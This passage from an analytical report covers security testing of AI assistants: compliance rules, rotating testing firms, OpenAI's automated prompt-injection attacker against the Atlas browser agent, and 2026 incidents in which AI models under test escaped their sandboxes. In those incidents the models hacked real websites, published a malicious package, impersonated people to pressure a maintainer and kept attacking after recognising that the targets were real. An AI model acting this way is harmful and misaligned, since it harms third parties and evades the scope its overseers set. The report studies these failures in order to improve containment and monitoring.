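| Edited system prompt | Only if it changes what the assistant may do | Attack success rates, until the bank reruns the attacks | Limits enforced by ordinary code, and most severity ratings |
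| New tool | Yes | Severity ratings, accepted risks and findings about what a hijacked assistant can reach | Tests of the login page, servers and other parts that the tool doesn't touch |
| New document source | Yes, if outsiders can write to it | The threat model, and any conclusion that strangers can't get text to the model | Limits on what each tool can do |

New tools and sources don't always require a complete new test. With five tools and four sources, the assistant has 20 routes by which text from a source could trigger a tool. A sixth tool adds four routes, and a fifth source then adds six more. The testers can concentrate on these ten, but somebody should also reread the old findings, because CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on software flaws that had looked harmless on their own.

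Future versions of PCI DSS may deal with some of this. In June 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council began work on the next version and invited suggestions that could support "future technology and AI innovation".

### What the EU's AI rules add

The EU's AI Act adds little outside security testing for the bank. It requires the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice to help developers comply, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide these models, so it doesn't cover a bank that rents one.

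According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, developers who sign the code must have independent external evaluators examine their models. They are exempt if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

The code defines independence more strictly than PCI DSS does. In the text published by the European Commission (2025), an independent external evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. An employee of the developer could not qualify, and a testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer probably shouldn't, though the definition doesn't set a limit.

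The code's evaluations also address large-scale risks, such as those to public health and safety, while the bank needs to know whether its assistant will show one customer's payments to another. The code treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a different version. The bank has added its own tools, so even an excellent outside evaluation of the supplier's model would not cover the version its customers use.

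The AI Act would impose more requirements if the assistant helped decide who gets a loan, because the Act classes that use as high-risk. High-risk systems must have adequate cybersecurity, but the provider can generally assess this itself.

### The case for changing firms

PCI DSS and DORA both let a client use the same outside firm indefinitely. EY presents rotating firms as a way to stay compliant with DORA, but DORA requires only that some testers be external. Foresite's *Pros and cons of vendor rotation for security testing* and Cobalt both say no regulation requires clients to rotate firms.

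The advice to rotate testing firms goes back to at least 2010, when the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gave it in a white paper. Many companies have since made it internal policy. Large companies often keep a panel of three or four approved firms and replace one each year, according to *Panel Selection of Penetration Testing Vendors* (2015), which questions whether this produces better results.

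VLCM's *Choosing the Right Time to Switch Penetration Testing Providers* warns that testers who know a system too well can become complacent, and compares them to developers who can't see their own mistakes. This is plausible, but VLCM gives no evidence that testers get worse as they become familiar with a system.

There is better evidence that a new person brings something different. Triaxiom Security's *Should I Change Penetration Testing Companies Each Year?* acknowledges that a different engineer will sometimes find things the last one missed, as happened repeatedly on the university network. Methods can also differ between firms. Foresite says that it and some other firms have developed their own exploits, so changing firms exposes the system to attacks it hasn't faced.

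### The case for staying

Atredis' *Revolving Door Pentesting* (2018) compares a new testing firm to a new employee. Testers have to learn which mistakes the client's developers tend to make, how to avoid crashing the test system and who can restart it if they do. A client that changes firms every year pays for this learning every year. Returning testers can start from the ideas they had at the end of the previous test.

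Changing firms leaves less time for testing. Suppose a test lasts ten days, and a new firm spends three of them learning the system while a returning firm needs half a day. The new firm would have seven days left for testing and the returning firm 9.5, so the new firm would have to find about 36% more per remaining day to match it.

A new firm might well find more flaws than the returning one, which has already found those that suit its skills. In the bug bounty data, the number of flaws found per researcher fell steadily.

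A new tester can learn a small chatbot in about a day, which leaves most of the week for attacking it. The bank's assistant takes longer to learn because it connects to card systems, customer accounts and perhaps decades-old banking software, so keeping the same firm is more valuable there.

Atredis also describes clients who boast that new testers come in every year and find the same bugs. It thinks returning testers would most likely have found new ones. These clients may instead have left the old bugs unfixed, which is common enough in Cobalt's records. In that case, neither a new firm nor the old one would help much until the clients fixed them.

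Changing firms also creates administrative work. Cobalt's *Myth Busting* lists new contracts, compliance reviews and access permissions, along with the loss of past data that would show whether security is improving. NetSPI's *Should I Stay or Should I Go* makes similar points. A client can avoid some of this data loss by keeping its own record of every finding, in its own format.

### Who is giving the advice

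Nearly all of these arguments come from companies with something to sell. EY benefits if clients look for new testers, while Atredis, Cobalt and NetSPI benefit if clients stay. Triaxiom Security, which the newsletter tl;dr sec counts among the firms that recommend consistency, openly says it doesn't want its clients to leave. The newsletter also warns that much of the guidance on buying tests is biased by where it comes from.

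The argument could be right even though it comes from a seller, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A good experiment would randomly assign half of a large group of similar systems to keep their testing firm and half to change it, with the same number of paid days for each system. Researchers would then compare how many new valid findings each group received, how severe they were and how many planted flaws the testers missed. The studies of people and tools earlier in this report compared testers who were all new to the system, so they don't show what a returning tester would find.

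Cobalt can give a returning client either the same testers or new ones. It could use its records to answer part of the question by comparing how the two groups do on repeat tests of the same application. This would at least give an estimate of the effect of changing testers within one firm.

### Keeping the firm, changing the people

As a compromise, several sellers recommend that clients keep the same firm but ask for different testers. Atredis suggests this for clients who want "fresh eyes", and Cobalt calls it the best practice. Project managers, contracts and records stay the same, and the new testers can ask their colleagues how the system works.

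The firm has to be large enough to send different testers. Cobalt says it has more than 450, but concedes that a client of a consultancy with only five might do better to change firms. The client should also ask for the testers' names, since a firm could otherwise send the same person again or assign a junior tester.

New testers from the same firm may still use the same checklist, tools and AI agent. This compromise helps when the previous tester was careless or lacked a particular skill, but much less when the firm's method has a gap. For example, it would be a poor choice if the firm were good at testing web applications but had never attacked an AI model.

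The bank could instead occasionally bring in a second firm alongside its regular one, as Foresite recommends. If both test the same version of the assistant at the same time, the bank can compare the firms fairly and see how much their findings overlap. With yearly rotation, the new firm tests a different version, so a longer report might only mean that the bank added features.

Two parallel tests cost roughly twice as much as one, so for the bank's assistant it makes sense to keep one firm that knows the card systems and add a second when the bank introduces a new model or a powerful tool. The second firm should specialise in attacks on AI models and start without seeing the first firm's report.

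Clients can also check whether a firm reports flaws they already know about. The tl;dr sec guide suggests this check and calls known flaws that are still open and within the test's scope "canary bugs". It takes little effort but gives only a rough measure. If a firm finds two out of five, its true detection rate for such flaws could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A firm that misses all five when they are easy to find is probably worth replacing.

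### Continuous automated attacks

Changing firms doesn't help find flaws in the months between tests. Kroll, which also sells security services, argues in *Continuous Penetration Testing* (2026) that quarterly or yearly tests can miss important flaws and that testing should be continuous.

Frequent testing can make up for a low detection rate. Suppose a change introduces a flaw at a random point in the year, and a yearly test has a 50% chance of finding it. On average, the flaw will survive for 18 months: six months until the next test, plus another year because that test may miss it. A weekly automated test with a 10% chance of finding it would take under ten weeks on average. This assumes that each run has an independent chance of finding the flaw, whereas a tool that can't detect that kind of flaw will miss it every week.

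OpenAI continuously tests ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that it launched in October 2025. Within days of the launch, users were posting successful prompt injections. One attack, Fortune (2025) reported, hid copy commands behind the buttons on a web page. When the agent clicked a button, it could replace the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link without detecting the change.

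In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an AI model that the company had trained to attack the browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for attacks that succeed. The model writes an injection and tries it in a simulator. It then gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the attack and tries again.

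In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI reports that its automated testing system found attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in reports from outsiders. This is good evidence that automated testing adds to human testing. But OpenAI gives no figures for how many of the human testers' attacks the system missed. The search also covered only prompt injection, so a bank would still need someone to test its login page and databases.

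The attacking model has an advantage over outside testers because it can use the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. But it is not an independent tester, because OpenAI built both the attacker and the target, decides which successes matter and chose what to publish. A weakness in how OpenAI thinks about attacks could affect the training of both models.

OpenAI used the new attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users. It also found ways to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. Each such model update makes earlier attack success rates out of date, including those from outside tests. If a company updates its model every month, a yearly test report will describe an old version for most of the year. The outside firm can partly solve this by giving the client its attacks in a form that can be rerun.

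The client shouldn't train or adjust the assistant on all of those attacks, because resisting them would then prove little. An outside firm could keep some attacks secret and run them itself after each major update.

Automated runs probably can't replace the yearly test under PCI DSS either. Its guidance describes penetration testing as "a highly manual process" and gives the objective as an attack by "a competent manual attacker". The current standard assumes a human tester, although an AI agent that ranks above most professionals on a university network may be more competent than many of the people who now do this work.

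## The 2026 testing incidents: when tests reach systems outside their scope

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had acted against real systems or people during security tests. The models were the attackers in these tests, which measured how well they could hack. The tests were usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. To see the most a model could do, the testers had removed some of the safeguards that normally block hacking.

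Clients who buy ordinary penetration tests face a similar risk because many testers now use AI agents. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, most of the testers who used AI agents went outside the scope.

### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular runs such tests for several AI developers. In one scenario, it simulated a medium-sized company to see whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from its main database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers chose a fictional company name but missed a little-known website with the same name. The model's instructions included the company name and the addresses in the simulated network where it should look for the target.

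The models' instructions also said they had no internet access, but the connection was open. In a few runs, models found the real website and broke into it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked a real company's website instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two, it decided the company must be part of the exercise.

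Anthropic found two more incidents in Irregular's environment. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public Python package registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the other incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it worked out that the company was real.

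OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) reports that a model exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target, then operated the site using credentials it had found. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The errors in Irregular's environment therefore affected at least three competing developers.

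OpenAI and Anthropic both call the open connection a misconfiguration, but Anthropic also blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Both explanations could be right, because Irregular considers internet access necessary for some realistic tests, so it has to agree with each client which tests should have it.

The number of incidents is also unclear. Irregular argues that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Counting causes helps Irregular decide what to repair, but someone also has to count the victims to know how many organisations need a warning.

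### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it found them only on 24 July, after searching the records of 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs contained the attacks. Someone who read 1,000 random records would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,000 for an even chance. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks either.

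Irregular says automated monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is full of behaviour that looks malicious. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the runs that go outside the scope and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one run in 10,000 goes outside the scope, reviewers would have to check about 500 false alarms to find it.

The testers didn't need to judge the model's behaviour to catch these incidents, because if a model should have no internet access, any connection from the test network to an outside address is a fault. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every possible internet connection before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

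Irregular also plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because people keep registering new domains. Woodward points out that this helps only if the real domain became relevant after Irregular designed the test. In its post, Irregular also blames human oversight and the obscurity of the website, and Woodward objects that it does not say which explanation applies. The matching name would have been harmless in all these cases if the connection had been closed.

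### One testing company with several clients

When several developers use the same testing company, one mistake can affect all of them. Suppose each testing company has a 5% chance per year of letting a model out of its test environment. If three developers use three unrelated companies, there is a 14% chance that at least one developer will have an incident, but only a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three will. If they all use the same company, and a fault in its environment affects every client, the chance of an incident falls to 5%, but it would affect all three.

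Each developer's own risk is 5% either way. The shared failure is worse for the supply of tests because it can interrupt work for several developers at once. Irregular paused the affected evaluations after the incidents, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations when it found the first signs of trouble. If several developers were about to release models, they could all lose the same outside check.

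Sharing a supplier also helps because a warning can reach the other clients quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If OpenAI had used an unrelated company, that company would have had less reason to search its records.

A second testing company reduces dependence on the first only if its tools and environment are different. Two companies might rent the same simulated network or use the same software to separate it from the internet. An earlier incident at OpenAI shows why sharing software could matter. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an internal test that gave them no direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that supplied the test environment with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,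 and took the test's solutions from its production database.

Any testing company that used a vulnerable version of Artifactory in the same way could have had the same problem, even if its testers had different blind spots. Before hiring a second company, a client should therefore ask both companies who built their test environments and what software keeps the models inside them.

Even when the test environments are completely different, a model could get out of any of them. With the 5% risk in the example, hiring a second company raises the developer's chance of at least one incident to almost 10% a year. The second company may still be worth hiring for the flaws it finds, but the developer needs to check that company's containment as well as its skill.

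### Internet access left on deliberately

AISI deliberately gave models internet access in its own environment so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker.

The test began on 25 July and involved seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, ten of which included a total of 19 actions outside the scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

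In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

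One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Mythos 5 went outside the scope in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but the runs were not independent. Some agents had help or opportunities that others did not, which makes the comparison between models less reliable.

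The instructions specified which simulated networks the agents should attack and which systems were off limits, but didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but had not previously thought that models trained to behave well needed to be told to leave real people alone.

AISI also made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the scope. The mistake cannot explain every violation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

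On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the agents had already been active for about three days. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later that day.

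According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, OpenAI said that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". AISI agrees, because it had turned off filters that the public versions have. That is reassuring for most users, but less so for anyone planning another test, because testers often need to turn off the same filters.

| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test | OpenAI's internal test |
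|---|---|---|---|
| How the models got online | Connection open by mistake | Connection open on purpose | Models exploited an unknown flaw |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, while searching old records | AISI's security team | Security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Known effect | Models broke into real organisations | Malicious actions against real people, but no harm found | Models broke into Hugging Face |
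| Most useful extra control | Check the connection before the test | Restrict what agents can do online | Add a second barrier and watch the test live |

The last row suggests why one rule, such as "no internet access", is not enough. It would have prevented AISI's incident if AISI had enforced it, but Irregular's clients thought they already had such a rule, and OpenAI's models got around the barrier.

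AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved. A new model version is therefore a significant change for the testers' own environment, just as it is for a bank's AI assistant. Testers should recheck their containment before putting a more capable model inside it.

### What the scope should now include

A human tester who finds a link to an unrelated company usually knows to leave it alone, but an AI agent may treat anything it can reach as part of the task. The scope of a test run by an AI agent therefore needs to be more detailed than usual.

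| Subject | Failure in 2026 | What the scope should state |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use | AISI's agents could contact real people | Which outside addresses the agent may contact and why, with all others blocked |
| Credentials | GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token it found in public | Which credentials the agent may use and on which systems, and what happens when it finds others |
| Monitoring | AISI noticed after about three days | Who watches the test live, and what triggers an alert |
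| Stopping | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system | Which events end the run automatically, such as contact with an unlisted address |
| Notification | AISI told OpenAI six days after detecting the activity | Who contacts the client, the model's developer and any outside victim, and how soon |

The rule on credentials needs some care, because a penetration tester often has to use a stolen password to show what it gives access to. For the company chatbot, the client could let an agent use any password it finds inside the test copy, but only on that copy. If the same password also opens the email supplier's administration page, the agent should report it without logging in.

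Testers could restrict the agent's internet use and still give it tools, either by downloading them in advance or by letting the agent reach only a few approved download sites. This would make the test slightly less realistic. It would also leave some risk, since OpenAI's models escaped through the software that supplied approved packages.

Telling the agent about these limits is worthwhile but unreliable. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained what was in scope. But when AISI later replayed its own scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The network should therefore also block forbidden connections.

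The client also can't give permission on behalf of other organisations. Irregular and its clients could agree to attack a simulated company, but the owner of the real website had not consented. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that it is unclear whether any authority has opened an investigation. A client should specify in the contract who will pay for repairs if an agent damages another organisation's systems, because the usual agreement between client and tester doesn't bind that organisation.

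Finally, the scope should require testers to clean up after themselves. Failure to do so was a problem before AI agents. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how the agency's red team got into an organisation through a web shell, a program for controlling a server through a web page. An outside tester had left it behind after an earlier security assessment. CISA's team went on to take control of the organisation's main network and several sensitive business systems.

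A real attacker could have used the same web shell, so the earlier test added a serious flaw, though its findings may have been useful. Testers can reduce this risk by listing every account, file and program they create and having a second person check that all of them have been removed. For an AI agent, the test software should record these automatically, since AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left on the site.

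### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security company Cathedral used AI agents to enter some of Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software from other companies, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

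Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase of the attack. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Even with those days added, the attack was much shorter than the 12 weeks that DORA requires for a threat-led bank test.

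The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within its permission. Cathedral says it worked under Anthropic's vulnerability reporting programme, which lets outsiders test certain systems, and minimised its access to data. Anthropic says Cathedral broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting.

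Permission from Anthropic might not have been enough, because the software belonged to other companies. Cathedral says it notified those companies about the flaws afterwards, but that is not the same as getting their consent before testing. Neither side has named the companies, so outsiders cannot check what their rules allowed.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about seriousness partly because they disagree about what Cathedral's success implies. In its draft report, Cathedral argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that US companies should take this as a warning. Anthropic replies that Cathedral has exaggerated the implications for national security. The agents saw some business contact details and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the code for Anthropic's AI systems or its model weights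 (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Each company has a reason to describe the incident in its own way. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Washington Post*'s invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but acknowledged that many companies find this difficult.

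Stamos's view seems fair. Salary data and private messages are sensitive in themselves, and they could help an attacker deceive or blackmail employees who have access to more important systems. But the agents' success with business software is poor evidence of how well Anthropic protects its model weights. If anything, their earlier failures weakly suggest that Anthropic's own software could resist this particular attacker for a few days.

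### What an uninvited test adds and what it costs

Anthropic had invited outsiders in general to report flaws, but it had not hired Cathedral or agreed to this attack in advance, so Cathedral could choose a route that a contracted tester might have had to leave out. Clients often exclude other companies' software from a test because getting consent takes time, but a criminal would attack it anyway. A tester without a contract can therefore reveal a weakness in how the client chose the scope.

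Such a test can also show how defenders react without the warning the university's IT staff had. Anthropic had to respond to Cathedral as it would to an unknown intruder. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

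"Some" of the activity could mean nearly all of it or very little. In a contracted covert test, the testers and defenders can compare their records afterwards and see which actions raised an alert. Here, the two sides do not agree that Cathedral disclosed all its actions, so the incident is a much less useful measure of Anthropic's defences.

Outsiders also don't know how many other teams have tried. Suppose 20 teams attacked Anthropic and only Cathedral got in. The public would hear the same story as if only Cathedral had tried, although the 19 failed attempts would suggest much stronger defences. Clients can avoid this problem in a contracted test by asking the testers to report every route they tried, including those that failed.

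Some of the harm falls on people who had no say in the testing. Anthropic's employees did not agree to let strangers see their pay or messages. The staff who used the business software also lost access to it, because Anthropic disabled it until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. Anthropic also had to investigate the intrusion as if it might be hostile, and inform federal officials.

A client could get most of the benefits of uninvited testing, with fewer drawbacks, by hiring a firm for a covert test that includes its suppliers. The client would need the suppliers' consent, but it could plant fake salary records and messages in the connected systems as targets. The firm would record everything its agents did. The client would still choose the firm and the general limits, so uninvited testers would remain useful for checking whether those limits made sense.

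Clear programme rules would also help. A company that invites reports from strangers should say whether they may attack its suppliers' software and what to do if they reach personal data. One reasonable rule is to stop after one harmless example, as a careful penetration tester would. The company should also ask for a complete record of the test, because without one it cannot tell whether anyone copied data or left a way back in.

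### How testing practice has changed

Since its incident, AISI has required a specific reason for giving a model internet access in these simulated networks. It is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route and searching older tests for incidents it may have missed.

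Irregular has disabled the affected test, increased its manual review of what models do and formed an internal team to question its assumptions about containment. It also plans to publish a white paper on safer testing. Woodward told The Record that Irregular's account is less useful because it includes no dates, names of people responsible for the changes or ways to verify them. Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, said Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling such tests.

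Anthropic now argues that test environments need the same security standards as other systems that run its models. By that standard, Irregular should have an outside firm, as well as its internal team, attack its environment before clients put powerful models in it. The firm could start with a harmless program that tries every available route to the internet, which would reveal an open connection without using a model that can hack.

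OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring, stopping conditions and notification. It had tightened the controls on its own systems after the Hugging Face incident, even though this slowed its research. Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring and closer checks on its suppliers.

Disclosures continued after those efforts. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by 10 September, Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model entering other organisations' systems without permission. Earlier that month, Anthropic had introduced a system that monitors business customers' use of its models for misuse without retaining their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The system may help with attacks by customers,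 but it would not close an open connection in a tester's environment.

Some people suspected that the companies were using the incidents to advertise their models' power. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this idea in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He thinks the companies need much better security and should be testing their models' hacking ability even more than outside evaluators do. More in-house testing would leave fewer outside environments to secure, but the Hugging Face incident happened during an in-house test.

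The outside reviews of the incidents also share a reviewer. Anthropic and AISI both planned to have METR examine what happened, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. One reviewer can compare the cases and notice patterns that each organisation would miss on its own. But if METR misunderstands why models leave their test environments, the same mistake could affect all three reviews. Redwood's involvement provides some protection in OpenAI's case, especially if its researchers reach their own conclusions from the records before they see METR's.
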